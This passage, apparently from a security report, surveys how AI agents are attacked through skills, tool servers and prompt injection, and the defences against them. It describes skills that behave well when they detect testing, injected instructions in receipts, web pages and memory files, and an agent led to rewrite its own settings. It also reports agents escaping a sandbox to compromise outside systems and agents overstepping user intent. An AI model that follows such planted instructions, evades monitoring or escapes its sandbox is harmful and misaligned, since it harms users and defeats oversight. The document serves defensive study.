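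A skill can also behave well while someone is testing it. Ordinary malware often looks for signs of a sandbox, and Ji and colleagues point out that a skill can ask the agent whether it seems to be running in one. They connect this to Fred Cohen's 1987 result that no detector can be perfect. If a perfect detector existed, an attacker could write a program that runs the detector on itself, does nothing if the answer is "malicious" and causes harm if the answer is "safe". Either answer would be wrong. A detector can still reject every harmful program, but only if it also rejects some harmless ones.

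Two skills that are each harmless alone can be dangerous together. One might read customer records to write a summary, and another might post summaries to a public page. Guo and colleagues look for such combinations by labelling what each skill takes in and puts out, then searching for risky links between labels. A registry with 10,000 skills has nearly 50 million pairs, and testing them all in a sandbox at SkillDetonate's speed would take one machine about 240 years. A company with 50 approved skills has 1,225 pairs, which would take about two days. But each skill the company added would create at least 50 more pairs to test, and chains of three or more skills would remain untested.

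Whether an action is harmful can also depend on what the user wants. If a skill copies a folder to an outside server, that is fine when the user asked for a backup there, but it is a data leak when the user only asked the agent to tidy the folder. A check before installation can't distinguish these cases, because the skill's files are identical in both and the user hasn't asked for anything yet.

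## What can stop an attack while the agent is running?

Controls that act while the agent is running can use information that isn't available at installation, such as what the user asked for, what the agent has read so far and where it is about to send data. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, divides these controls into two kinds. Probabilistic controls, such as training and classifiers, make an attack less likely to work. Deterministic controls, such as a block on network traffic, apply the same rule whatever the model has read. The Forum advises against relying on detection alone.

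### Training the model to resist

Developers train models to follow a hierarchy of instructions, in which the system prompt outranks anything in a web page or a tool result. Some also use reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour, to train models to consider security as they reason.

Testers measure resistance by giving an agent an ordinary task, planting hostile instructions in the material it reads, and counting how often it follows them. A real attacker can try again, so testers also report the chance of at least one success within a set number of attempts. An adaptive attacker changes the attack after each failure.

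In May 2026, Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 4.7 on Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark from the testing company Gray Swan. Single attacks succeeded about 0.1% of the time, and attackers with 100 adaptive attempts succeeded about 5 to 6% of the time. In a Gray Swan test of Claude Opus 4.5, a few model generations earlier, the success rates were 4.7% for one attempt and 63% for 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The two tests may have differed in detail, but a drop that large is probably real progress.

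Anthropic's results for newer models come from another Gray Swan benchmark, which covers indirect prompt injection, or attacks planted in outside content. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes figures from Anthropic's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. Attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5. Among other companies' models, Muse Spark had the lowest rate at 16.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 20.0%.

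The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real browsing, a true attack success rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in 20.

On December 1, 2026, Gray Swan published its own comparison, the Frontier Hazard Tracker. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attempts, and Anthropic's models were close behind (iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*). Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did much worse. The rate was 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and, according to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A company that chooses an open model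 to keep its data in-house may therefore need stronger controls around the model.

The tracker is more independent than a system card. Gray Swan (2026) pays for its public tests itself and controls what it publishes, although AI labs also hire it for private evaluations. Nvidia helped develop 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks, and its model still had the worst reported injection score. But the tracker's figures shouldn't be combined with Anthropic's from July into one ranking. Opus 5 scored 2.0% in July, which would have put it ahead of both Gemini models, so the attacks or settings probably differed.

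Companies' own reports are even harder to compare because they use different tests. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI used an internal test of connectors, according to VentureBeat, while Anthropic used outside benchmarks and its own browser test. Results also depend on how the attack arrives. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 resisted attacks in the chat well but did worse when they came through tools and outside content.

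Gray Swan ran a public contest with AI labs and the US and British government institutes for AI testing, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. Every model failed at least once. Contestants also had to keep the user from noticing the attack (Dziemian 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*).

All these rates are for hostile text in material the agent reads while it works. They are weak evidence about hostile skills, which the agent reads as guidance for the task.

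### A thousand hostile documents

A 0.1% success rate sounds negligible, but agents read a lot. If each hostile document succeeds with probability p, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one success in n documents is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1% and n = 1,000, P is about 63%. If the true rate is 0.05%, which also rounds to 0.1%, P is about 39%.

The calculation assumes that one failure says nothing about the next attempt. Benchmarks that report several numbers of attempts give a way to check this:

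| Model | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The prediction is too high in every row. Rounding could explain the gap for Opus 4.7, but not for the other models. A likelier explanation is that some test scenarios are easy to attack and fall early, while others resist almost everything, so more attempts on them add few successes.

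The 63% is therefore a poor estimate for an attacker who sends 1,000 versions of a document to one well-defended agent. It is a better estimate for 1,000 documents spread over many different tasks, since each document has a new chance of reaching an easy target. Even then it may be too high, because skilled people write the benchmark attacks and much of the hostile text online is cruder. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, Ross McKerchar's article for the security company Sophos, cites a Google study of public web pages that found everything from pranks to attempts to steal data. Malicious attempts in that study rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. How many such attempts a typical agent encounters in a year is unknown.

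### Screening tool results

A second model can check a tool result before the agent reads it. In Claude Code and Claude Cowork, tool calls pass through a proxy, a program that relays traffic, and the proxy can have a classifier inspect the results. Anthropic says the classifier can be a small, fast model because it doesn't have to do the agent's work. The company accepts the delay from this check because it can't detect an attack in a tool result from the logs afterwards.

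Developers can also mark outside text so that the model recognises it as data, for example by changing how it looks throughout. Another kind of filter, described by Frontier Model Forum, stops an agent from automatically opening a web address that isn't already in a public index. This is because an attacker can build an address that contains stolen data, as ForcedLeak did with the address of an image.

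Filters do well against known attacks and much worse against attackers who study them. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found this with their own filter, and McKerchar cites a study by Nasr and colleagues in which human attackers got past all 12 injection defences tested. A filter's score on a fixed list of attacks is therefore weak evidence of how it would do against a determined attacker. Filters still make attacks harder and catch the cruder ones.

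### Asking the user

Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely, but the agent needed the user's approval to change a file, run a command or use the network. A user could stop an attack that needed one of those steps by refusing the request. But users approved about 93% of requests, and Anthropic found that the more requests people saw, the less attention they paid to each.

The 93% approval rate shows how rarely people refuse a request, which makes refusal an unlikely end to an attack that looks routine. It is not an error rate, because most requests are probably harmless and a careful user would approve nearly all of them. Experienced users let the agent proceed without asking permission about twice as often as new users did, but they also interrupted it more often. Interrupting can stop an attack only if users notice when the agent goes off course, which gets harder as agents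 write longer commands and work in teams.

Anthropic later added an automatic mode, in which a classifier decides whether each command may run. It blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands, or about two in a job with 500 of them. It misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, where the agent goes beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic measured this rate on agents that overstepped on their own, so the classifier could miss more when an attacker writes commands to look innocent. We can't tell from these numbers whether the classifier is better than human approvers, because nobody has published how many of the 93% of requests that people approved were harmful.

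Approval works better when it is rare and specific. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends showing the reviewer the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. In Invariant Labs' demonstration, a dialog like that would have shown the login key that Cursor's dialog hid. McKerchar would also tie each approval to one request with a passkey (a login that uses a fingerprint or face scan), so that a hijacked agent couldn't imitate the user's click or reuse an old approval. Because this takes time and people still approve without thinking when asked too often, he would reserve it for actions that are hard to undo and for changes to the agent's own tools and permissions.

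### Checkpoints on tool calls

A tool gateway checks each call against a policy before passing it on. In one example from Google Cloud, a company's coding agent uses a skill to install software packages, and an attacker alters the skill so that it always adds a malicious one. The gateway allows only four named packages, so when the agent requests the attacker's package along with `lodash`, which is allowed, the gateway refuses the call.

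The rule works even if the attacker has completely deceived the model. But it identifies approved packages by name, so if someone hijacked `lodash`, the gateway would let the hijacked version through unless the rule also required a specific version.

Checking whether a call fits the user's task is harder. In an example from OpenAI, an agent that processes invoices finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor is approved and the price is under the limit, so an ordinary payment rule would allow it. But the employee asked for invoice processing, and a renewal commits the company to a contract. OpenAI would limit the agent's authority to the task and require separate approval for new commitments.

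Neither OpenAI nor Google gives a measured success rate for gateways, and a single rate might not mean much. If all calls pass through a gateway with exact rules, it blocks every call that breaks the rules but still allows harmful calls that follow them. Its effectiveness therefore depends on how tightly a company can write the rules without blocking useful work. McKerchar suggests first running the gateway in a mode that only logs what the rules would have blocked.

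### Rules that depend on what the agent has read

Sending an email is usually harmless but becomes risky when the agent has just read a stranger's web page, so some policies take the session's history into account.

In agents built with Google Cloud's development kit, loading a skill is a tool call, so a policy can block it. In Google Cloud's example, an administrator writes a rule in ordinary English that forbids the agent from loading any skill that can send messages or write to outside systems if the chat history contains content from inbound email, web pages or uploaded documents. If the agent reads a web page and then tries to load a skill for sending email, the policy check blocks it because the page is in the chat history. The agent can still summarise the page, but it doesn't get the tool that an injected instruction would need.

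Google's rule applies a principle that developers call the Agents Rule of Two. An agent should have at most two of three abilities: processing untrusted content, reaching sensitive systems, and changing things outside itself. Companies often need all three, though rarely at the same moment. The rule allows outbound actions until the agent reads something untrusted, so it restricts the agent less than removing those actions would.

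In the expense claim, however, the rule could block legitimate work. The hotel's receipt is an uploaded document, and submitting the charge writes to an outside system. If the agent tries to load its expenses skill after reading the receipts, the policy blocks it. The company would have to exempt the expense system. An attacker could then still use a malicious receipt to try to change the amount, but not to make the agent load an email skill.

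A rule on loading skills does nothing about an email skill that the agent loaded before it opened the web page, so the company needs a matching rule on sending email. Anthropic warns that an injection can end up in a memory file or a project's instruction file, which the agent reads again at every start. The next session then has a clean history but still reads the injection, and the rules won't apply unless the company treats stored notes as untrusted too. A rule in ordinary English also needs software to interpret it, and that software may misjudge an unusual case. A harness could avoid this by setting a simple marker whenever outside content enters the session.

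### Separating the plan from the data

Some researchers have tried to give agents the separation between commands and data that databases have. In the Dual LLM design, which Simon Willison proposed, one model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, while another reads the text but has no tools. CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, adds a program that controls how data moves between them. Applied to the expense claim, it would work roughly like this:

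1. The planning model reads only the employee's request and writes a short program: open each receipt, extract the vendor, date and amount, and submit them.
2. A model without tools reads each receipt and fills in those three values.
3. A special interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the values against a policy. A value from a receipt may go into the claim's amount field, for instance, but may not choose who receives an email.

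An instruction in the hotel's small print could produce a wrong amount, but it couldn't add a step to the program. Frontier Model Forum calls this a deterministic guarantee because the interpreter enforces the policy and no model has to detect the attack.

These designs make agents less flexible. In the expense claim, the agent learned only from the server's reply that the hotel charge needed an explanation. A program written in advance would need a branch for that reply, or the agent would have to stop and ask the employee. A request such as "do what my manager's email asks" is harder to handle because the plan itself is in the untrusted text. McKerchar says that companies have abandoned trials of agents with too many restrictions, and that no mainstream harness, including Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot's agent, had adopted these designs when he wrote.

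Skills are a particular problem for this approach because outsiders write them to shape the plan. If the planning model reads a skill, the skill's author can write steps into the program, but if only the model without tools reads it, the skill can't shape the plan. The design therefore protects against a hostile receipt far better than against a hostile expenses skill, although the interpreter's policy could still limit where the skill's steps send data.

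Some products use a weaker version. Anthropic describes helper agents that read untrusted content and return structured facts to the main agent instead of the raw text. It warns that the main agent may trust a helper's output more than an ordinary tool result, so an injection that gets past the helper could have more influence.

### Credentials that expire

Many attacks aim to steal login keys, as Karli's did. Short-lived credentials make this theft less useful because they soon stop working. OpenAI recommends that each task start with a token, a digital pass tied to the agent and to the person who requested the work. The agent's software exchanges it for narrower passes, each of which allows one kind of action on one resource for a short time.

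A company can also keep the key away from the agent entirely. The agent asks for an action by name, and a separate program adds the key and returns only the answer. McKerchar warns that if the agent still writes the web address, as in the simplest version, an attacker can direct the request to a server that collects the key. He recommends fixed tools that let the agent choose only a few parameters, such as which customer to look up. The agent can then no longer explore a new service on its own, so he would start with the three to five most sensitive connections.

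These measures don't help against misuse of access that the agent needs for its job, as in ForcedLeak.

Expiry also complicates the response to an attack. OpenAI warns that stopping a task may not cancel a pass that another service has already accepted, and that cancelling a pass doesn't stop work already under way. If a pass lasts an hour and someone stops the agent after ten minutes, an attacker who copied the pass could still use it for another 50. Responders therefore need a way to both stop the task and cancel the pass.

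### Sandboxes and egress controls

A sandbox limits what the agent's code can reach, whatever the model outputs. Claude Code's sandbox uses operating system features to let code read files but write only in the project folder, and to block network access unless the user allows it. Because the sandbox can contain most mistakes, the agent asks for permission less often, and Anthropic measured an 84% drop in requests. Fewer requests are more convenient and probably help users pay attention to the rest, but the 84% figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stops.

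Claude Cowork is for office workers, and Anthropic doesn't expect them to judge command-line instructions. It runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The virtual machine can reach only the folders the user selects, and the user's login keys stay outside it. Anthropic ran a phishing test on its own staff in which the malicious step came from the user. The company concluded that only limits of this kind would have stopped the attack, either a barrier around the credentials file or a block on the upload.

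Sandboxes have several known weaknesses:

- Some are off by default. McKerchar says users have to turn on the sandboxes in Claude Code and OpenClaw themselves.
- Local tool servers may run outside. Anthropic moved Cowork's out of the virtual machine, partly because some need to work with other programs on the computer. It treats them like any software a user installs, so a hostile local server isn't confined by the machine that confines the agent.
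- Security software may not be able to look in. Companies use endpoint detection, which watches for suspicious behaviour on each computer, and Cowork's virtual machine is opaque to it. Anthropic offers event logs afterwards but concedes that this isn't live monitoring.
- Agents sometimes get out. Shaket (2026), in *Agent harness engineering*, describes a case from July in which a leading lab's agents escaped their sandbox during an evaluation, reached the internet and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

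Egress controls limit where data can go, usually with a list of permitted destinations. They are especially useful with a sandbox such as Claude Code's, which lets code read many files, because stolen data doesn't harm its owner until it leaves the sandbox. The list is hard to maintain for a research agent, which needs to visit sites that nobody thought to list. McKerchar suggests that companies start by logging traffic, then add alerts for large uploads and newly registered domains. Those alerts could miss a slow leak to an established site.

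### The approved domain

The leak from Claude Cowork happened even though its sandbox worked as designed. The malicious file supplied an access key for the attacker's own Anthropic account, and Claude used it to upload the user's files to that account. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy inside the virtual machine that passes on only requests carrying the token issued for that session, so it rejects an attacker's key. The proxy also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. The check has to be on the user's side because a Cowork request reaching Anthropic's servers looks like any other customer's.

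Anthropic's lesson, that approving a domain allows every function it offers, also applies to a company that lets its agents reach a file-sharing service or a code-hosting site. Unless the company also checks which account a request uses and what the request does, its list of approved domains permits uploads to any account on the service, including an attacker's.

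## What do model makers and registries take on?

Anthropic could repair the Cowork leak itself because it runs both the proxy in the virtual machine and the service that accepted the files. It doesn't control a third party's tool server, and a registry has little control over a skill that someone has already downloaded. The companies' terms and manuals show how much they check despite these limits.

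### Anthropic's connector directory

Anthropic runs a directory of connectors, the tool servers that users link to Claude, which includes both its own and those of outside developers. When a developer submits a server, Anthropic automatically scans it against its policy and, by default, lists it with the label Community. Listings that look highly useful to Claude's users may then get a slower review in which people test each tool, and those that pass get the label Verified. Users can also add a server by its web address. Anthropic labels these servers Custom and does not review them.

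Anthropic automatically picks connectors for the closer review based on their usefulness, and developers can't apply for it. This directs reviewers to the connectors that most people will use, but a little-known connector with access to a company's whole document store could stay at Community indefinitely.

Anthropic now claims less for its Verified label than it did. In an earlier version of *Connector verification*, it wrote that it had reviewed connectors with the label "for quality and security". It now writes that it has tested their tools for quality and compatibility, and that verification "isn't a security audit". The new wording is more accurate, because testing whether each tool works wouldn't expose an operator who keeps copies of everything the agent sends.

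Anthropic's directory policy bans hidden instructions, descriptions that don't match what a tool does, and interference with other tools, which would cover Invariant Labs' shadowing attack. It also bans connectors that transfer money and software that directs Claude to fetch its instructions from elsewhere, as AIR's landing-page skill did. But a scan at submission can't catch later changes that break these rules.

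Some rules depend on the developer's word. Anthropic requires developers to verify that they control the web addresses their software uses, but unlike the MCP project's open registry, it doesn't ask for technical proof of ownership. Such proof would do little against an impostor like Karli, who owned the look-alike address.

Developers also partly influence when Claude asks for permission. They must annotate each tool as read-only or as able to change or delete data. Claude can run a read-only tool without asking the user each time, but it always asks before running a destructive one. Anthropic says missing annotations cause 30% of rejections. A wrong annotation is more dangerous than a missing one, because a destructive tool labelled read-only could run without asking the user if it got through the scan. Even a correctly labelled search tool sends its operator whatever the model puts in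 the query.

Because operators can change remote tools after approval, Anthropic keeps reviewing its directory and treats any tool outside it as untrusted. It regards local servers as software the user chose to install, and leaves administrators to decide which, if any, to allow.

Anthropic's directory policy mentions initial and ongoing reviews but sets no interval between them, so a customer can't tell when anyone last looked at a given connector. Under the terms that developers accept, Anthropic is "not obligated to monitor" their software, though it may test or remove any of it at any time and for any reason. Developers also agree to cover Anthropic against claims that arise from their software.

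The terms cover removing software from the directory but not disconnecting people who already use it. Directory and custom connectors run on the same infrastructure, so a user who has a delisted server's address might be able to add it again as a custom connector.

Anthropic says that when a provider moves its server to a new address, Claude keeps using the old address for existing connections and relabels the connector as Custom. This keeps people's work running, and it is harmless if the provider still owns the old address. But if the provider lets the domain lapse, someone else could buy it and receive calls from agents still using the old address. Noma's researchers similarly bought an expired domain that Salesforce still trusted.

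Administrators have firmer control on Team and Enterprise plans, where an owner must add a connector for the organisation before members can connect their own accounts. Winsome Marketing's *Claude Answers A Key Enterprise Security Question* (2026) reports that since June 2026 administrators have also been able to assign connectors through the company's login system, starting with Okta. These settings control who can use which connector, but they don't examine what a connected server sends back.

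According to Shopifreaks (2026), Anthropic opened Claude Code's plugin directory on GitHub on May 22, 2026, with automated screening for every plugin and a badge for those that pass a stricter human review. Anthropic warns that community plugins may install malicious software and advises people to read the source code before installing them. Many coding agent users could do that, but few would reread the code after every update.

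### The other vendors and registries

The other companies accept different amounts of responsibility, partly because some run a catalogue of third-party skills and tools while others mainly supply the agent.

| Company | What it does | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Scans submitted connectors, tests the tools of some, can delist any | Changes by the operator; the choice of local servers |
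| OpenAI | Protects the service and stored credentials where it hosts the agent | The agent's permissions and the outcome of its work; connectors the customer runs |
| Google | Lets administrators block the loading of a skill or a tool call | Writing the rules |
| Microsoft and GitHub | Removed Karli's copied projects; block the Plugin4Shell trick on GitHub | Attacks from a folder the user has agreed to trust |
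| Vercel (skills.sh) | Shows outside auditors' verdicts; removed Karli's skills | The audits |
| OpenClaw (ClawHub) | Screens new skills; bans accounts that publish malicious ones | The decision to install, which takes one command |

OpenAI divides responsibility according to who runs the harness. A customer that runs its own is responsible for the agent's environment, credentials and access, while OpenAI supplies the model. If OpenAI hosts the agent, it takes on more of the service's security, but the customer still decides which data the agent can reach and when a person must approve an action. The customer also remains responsible for any connector it manages, even when a hosted agent calls it. OpenAI leaves the review of tool vendors to the customer too, advising companies to ask vendors for their threat models and past security audits.

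In Google Cloud's system, an administrator's policy can intervene when an agent lists skills, loads one, opens a file that comes with it, or runs its script. A company could therefore let an agent follow a skill's written instructions but not run its code. This gives finer control than choosing whether to install a skill, though someone in the company has to decide what to allow for each one.

On skills.sh, outside companies issue the verdicts. For example, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *claude-api* (2026), an audit dated May 6, passes one of Anthropic's own skills, rates its risk level "SAFE" and lists the reasons. The date matters because Karli's skills turned harmful six days after their first installs, and an earlier pass would not have covered the change.

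Outside security companies, not the registries, found both Karli's skills and the five malicious ones that got past ClawHub's screening.

When a registry deletes a skill's listing, the copies already on users' disks remain, and agents keep loading them. To disable those copies, the harness would need to check installed skills against a list of recalled ones. Otherwise, users could keep running a skill for months after it was publicly known to be malicious.

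### What MCP requires

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification could impose requirements on every client and server, but much of its security advice is optional. Words such as "must" and "should" have their formal meaning only in capitals. The overview states in lower case that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", then uses the formal "SHOULD" to recommend that developers build consent into their applications. A harness that runs read-only tools without asking therefore goes against the principle but doesn't break a formal rule.

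The maintainers give more specific duties in the individual chapters and in Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, a guide for developers.

| | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | Treat a server's annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server; show the full command and get approval before a one-click installation of a local server; never reuse a login with a different authority | Let a person refuse any tool call; run local servers in a sandbox; highlight dangerous commands |
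| Servers | Reject access tokens issued for some other service; check every incoming request if they use authorization | Start users with minimal permissions and ask for more when needed |

The November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol made logins optional, so a server could comply without checking who was calling. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists tighter rules for clients that do log in. For example, when a login service identifies itself, the client must check that it is the expected one before continuing.

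The July version also gave developers new work. When a stateless server needs to remember something between calls, it gives the agent a reference to pass back as an ordinary input. The server's developer must check that the reference belongs to the caller, or one customer could use another's. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes the revision as moving critical security duties from the protocol to developers and the companies that run the servers.

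MCP can't enforce its own security principles, as its maintainers acknowledge, because it only defines the messages between client and server. Those messages look the same whether or not the user saw a consent dialog first. A registry or a large customer could test clients for the dialog and refuse those that lack it.

### The dispute over launching local servers

A harness starts a local tool server by running a command from the harness's settings. The two then exchange messages over standard input and output (stdio), a common way for programs on one computer to pass text to each other. Because the command runs before any messages are exchanged, anyone who can change it can run any program with the user's access, even one that isn't a tool server.

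OX Security, which sells software for securing applications, took this to Anthropic on January 7, 2026 and went public in April. In OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, the researchers describe it as a design flaw in the official software kits, which every developer who uses them inherits. They found four ways to exploit it:

- Some web applications for building agents let visitors enter a tool server's settings, in several cases without logging in.
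- Others allowed only certain commands, and the researchers got around the restriction.
- Hidden text on a web page could lead the coding editor Windsurf to add a server to its own settings and run the command without a single click, as BD TechTalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* explains.
- Nine of the 11 MCP registries they tried accepted a malicious test entry.

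The researchers ran commands on six live platforms, which is good evidence that the problem is real. Their estimate of up to 200,000 vulnerable installations is much less certain.

OX wanted Anthropic to change the software kits to run only commands declared in advance or on an approved list. This would protect every project built on the kits. Anthropic declined. It described the behaviour as an explicit part of how these servers work and the design as "a secure default", according to the reply quoted in flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*. OX says Anthropic added that cleaning up untrusted input was the developer's job.

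LangChain, which makes a popular toolkit for agents, gave the same answer, and Microsoft also called the behaviour expected. The companies' main argument was that a universal standard should be flexible and not limit which programs developers can launch. The security company ARMO argued that starting a tool server is no more dangerous than installing a code package, according to Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE*. Model Context Protocol's maintainers reason similarly in their security policy. They don't count harm from a malicious server as a vulnerability in the kit, because a server that someone chose to run can already run any code. They add that the kit's stdio connection "is not a sandbox" and that whoever deploys a server with reduced privileges has to enforce the limits.

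ARMO's comparison fits a developer who deliberately types an installation command, but not Windsurf, where a stranger's web page chose the command, or a public web form that passes a visitor's text to the launcher. As Anthropic maintains, those are mistakes by the application's author. But the same mistake in so many products suggests that the kits make it easy to make.

OX's remedy is weaker than the company claims. Its own researchers got past one product's list of approved programs by putting their command in the arguments to `npx`, an approved program that downloads and runs packages. Many local servers start through `npx`, so a useful list would have to control the arguments as well as the program's name. Neither proposal would stop a malicious package that declares its launch command accurately and then steals files.

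Repairs left to individual projects have been slow. When OX published, only three of the ten affected products it listed had a patch. The July specification's list of changes contains nothing on how harnesses launch local servers, but Model Context Protocol's security group includes isolating these processes among the topics it shares with the group that works on connections.

Calling the kit's default "secure" is generous, because the kit launches programs with the user's full access while the project's own guide recommends a sandbox. The default matters because most developers will keep it. OX counted five coding tools as vulnerable, but an attacker could exploit only Windsurf without any action by the user. A confirmation step in the harness therefore made a difference, even though the protocol stayed the same. But users approve most requests they see. The rule about showing the full command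 covers one-click installation, but it doesn't clearly cover an agent that edits its own settings file. A harness could close that gap by refusing to start any server that a person hasn't added.

### Low friction and a wide view

Registries have commercial reasons to keep checks light, since each check delays a listing and may drive an author to a competitor. *Anthropic Connector Submit*, a skill on ClawHub, guides developers through the six-page form for Anthropic's directory, which covers things like a privacy policy and safety annotations. By contrast, installing the skill takes one command.

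Anthropic wants its catalogue to grow too, and emphasises that listing is free. The directory ranks connectors by use, which gives attackers a reason to inflate their usage numbers. Claude can also suggest any listed connector in the chat when it seems relevant to the user's task. This includes Community connectors that nobody has reviewed in depth, though the user sees a reminder of this before connecting.

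The company that runs the harness is in the best position to notice an attack. A registry sees files and install counts, and a tool's operator sees only the calls to its own server. Anthropic logs the inputs and responses of tool calls and stores the login tokens for remote connectors in its own vault. It could compare a connector's behavior across many customers to spot a sudden request for unusual data. It could also stop using the tokens for a hostile connector, which would disable it for existing users as well as new ones.

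Vendors have reasons to hesitate before promising to watch tool traffic for attacks. Customers may not want a vendor searching that traffic, which can contain their most sensitive records, and the promise would expose the vendor to blame for each attack it missed. Anthropic's terms reserve the right to inspect but don't oblige the company to do so. Anthropic can also do less about desktop extensions, which run on the user's computer and store their credentials there, so it couldn't stop them by withholding tokens from its vault.

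## What do security companies sell, and what have enterprises put in place?

Security companies sell products for all the work that model makers and registries leave to their customers, such as choosing connectors, writing rules and watching what agents do. Agent Security Index (2026), a self-described independent catalogue, listed 102 of these companies on November 20, and 28 already belonged to a larger company.

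### Where the products sit

Scanners and inventories examine the components themselves. AIR Security, the company behind the brand-landingpage test, raised $50 million to sell such a product, according to Townsend (2026), in *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*. The product checks skills, plugins and tool servers for malicious instructions and excessive permissions. Agent Security Index's *Agent runtime security & posture* (2026) adds that it repeats the check after updates and filters untrusted input before the agent reads it. Only the filter could have helped against AIR's own test skill, because the skill's files never changed.

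An inventory shows what staff have installed. CrowdStrike builds its inventory with a sensor, a program on each computer that finds agents, tool servers and code editor extensions. The Next Web's *CrowdStrike put OpenAI in the product and Anthropic at the checkout* notes that CrowdStrike's offer for Codex users starts with an inventory because enterprises already run coding agents they can't fully see.

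Gateways sit between the agent and its tools. Palo Alto Networks sells one as part of Prisma AIRS, its AI security product. In its *From API to MCP Gateway*, the gateway filters the list of tools each agent receives, so a marketing agent's list leaves out a finance export tool. It can also limit where an export tool sends its files, and detect when a server adds a tool after approval. It does this only for traffic the customer routes through it. Geordie AI lists other things agents use, including direct calls to services such as Stripe, terminal commands and browser extensions.

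Endpoint monitoring watches the computer where the agent runs. CrowdStrike's Falcon Guardian, on sale since September 2026, links a user's prompt and the agent's use of tools and skills to the actions that follow on the machine, according to CrowdStrike (2026). It can detect a program reading login keys even if nobody knows which sentence in which skill led to it. It can't show what a remote tool server does with the data it receives.

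Identity and credential products control what an agent can access. CrowdStrike sells one that ties each agent to the people behind it and adjusts its access as the risk changes. Palo Alto Networks has a similar product called Idira. Both limit what a hijacked agent can reach, so they can work without recognising the attack.

Some products work inside the agent, often through the harness's hooks. CrowdStrike's Falcon Guardian uses hooks in Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and other agents to inspect prompts and block malicious activity. CrowdStrike acknowledges that hooks miss the model's response and can't catch every action. Hooks are also part of the harness's configuration, so a company has to store them where the agent can't edit them. Forever's researchers got Codex to rewrite its own settings.

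### What each product misses

The table compares products by their position, not by measured results. Each entry shows what that kind of product could see if a company installed it everywhere.

| Attack | Scanner or inventory | Gateway | Endpoint monitoring | Monitoring inside the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions in a skill | Partly seen; disguised text often passes | Unseen, except for tool calls routed through it | Resulting commands and file access | Loading of the skill; calls that follow |
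| Harmful script in a skill | Partly seen | Unseen | What the script does on the computer | The command that starts the script |
| Poisoned tool description | Partly seen | The description, if the server is routed through it | Unseen, except for effects on the computer | The resulting tool call |
| Hostile content from an honest tool | Unseen | The content, if the tool is routed through it | Unseen, except for effects on the computer | The content, if a hook can read tool results |
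| Component that changes after approval | Seen only on a repeat scan | Changed descriptions; a remote operator's conduct is unseen | Changed local files; remote changes are unseen | Unseen until the agent acts differently |
| Code flaw in an honest skill | Partly seen | Unseen | The attacker's command when it runs | The command the agent writes |
| Project file that changes the agent's settings | Unseen, unless it scans project folders | Unseen | The change to the settings file | The edit, unless it turns the monitor off |

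Identity products have no column because they don't check for any of these attacks. The other products must also distinguish attacks from legitimate activity. For example, an endpoint monitor that raises an alarm for every opened login key would also flag legitimate security-testing skills.

The gateway column has the most gaps. The malware in ClawHavoc and the skills.sh campaign arrived through skills and ran on the user's computer, so a gateway that handled only MCP traffic would have had nothing to inspect.

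### Few independent tests

There are few independent tests of these products. *GatewayBench* (2026) provides the best evidence on gateways. It tested seven of them with two OpenAI models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. Gateways that arrange tools in a hierarchy were much more robust against instructions hidden in tools than gateways that give the agent one flat list. The flat ones were faster and used fewer tokens when there were few tools, but their running time and token use grew in proportion to the number of irrelevant tools. Both results favor hierarchical gateways for a company with hundreds of tools. The results depended on the model and harness, so a buyer can't assume that a gateway will do as well with a different agent.

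Scanners for tool servers look weaker. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) ran Cisco's MCP scanner on 1,907 recorded agent sessions, some of which involved tampered tool servers. The scanner caught 15.9% of the tampered cases and wrongly flagged 16.3% of the clean ones. It was about as likely to flag a clean case as a tampered one, so its alarms did not help tell them apart.

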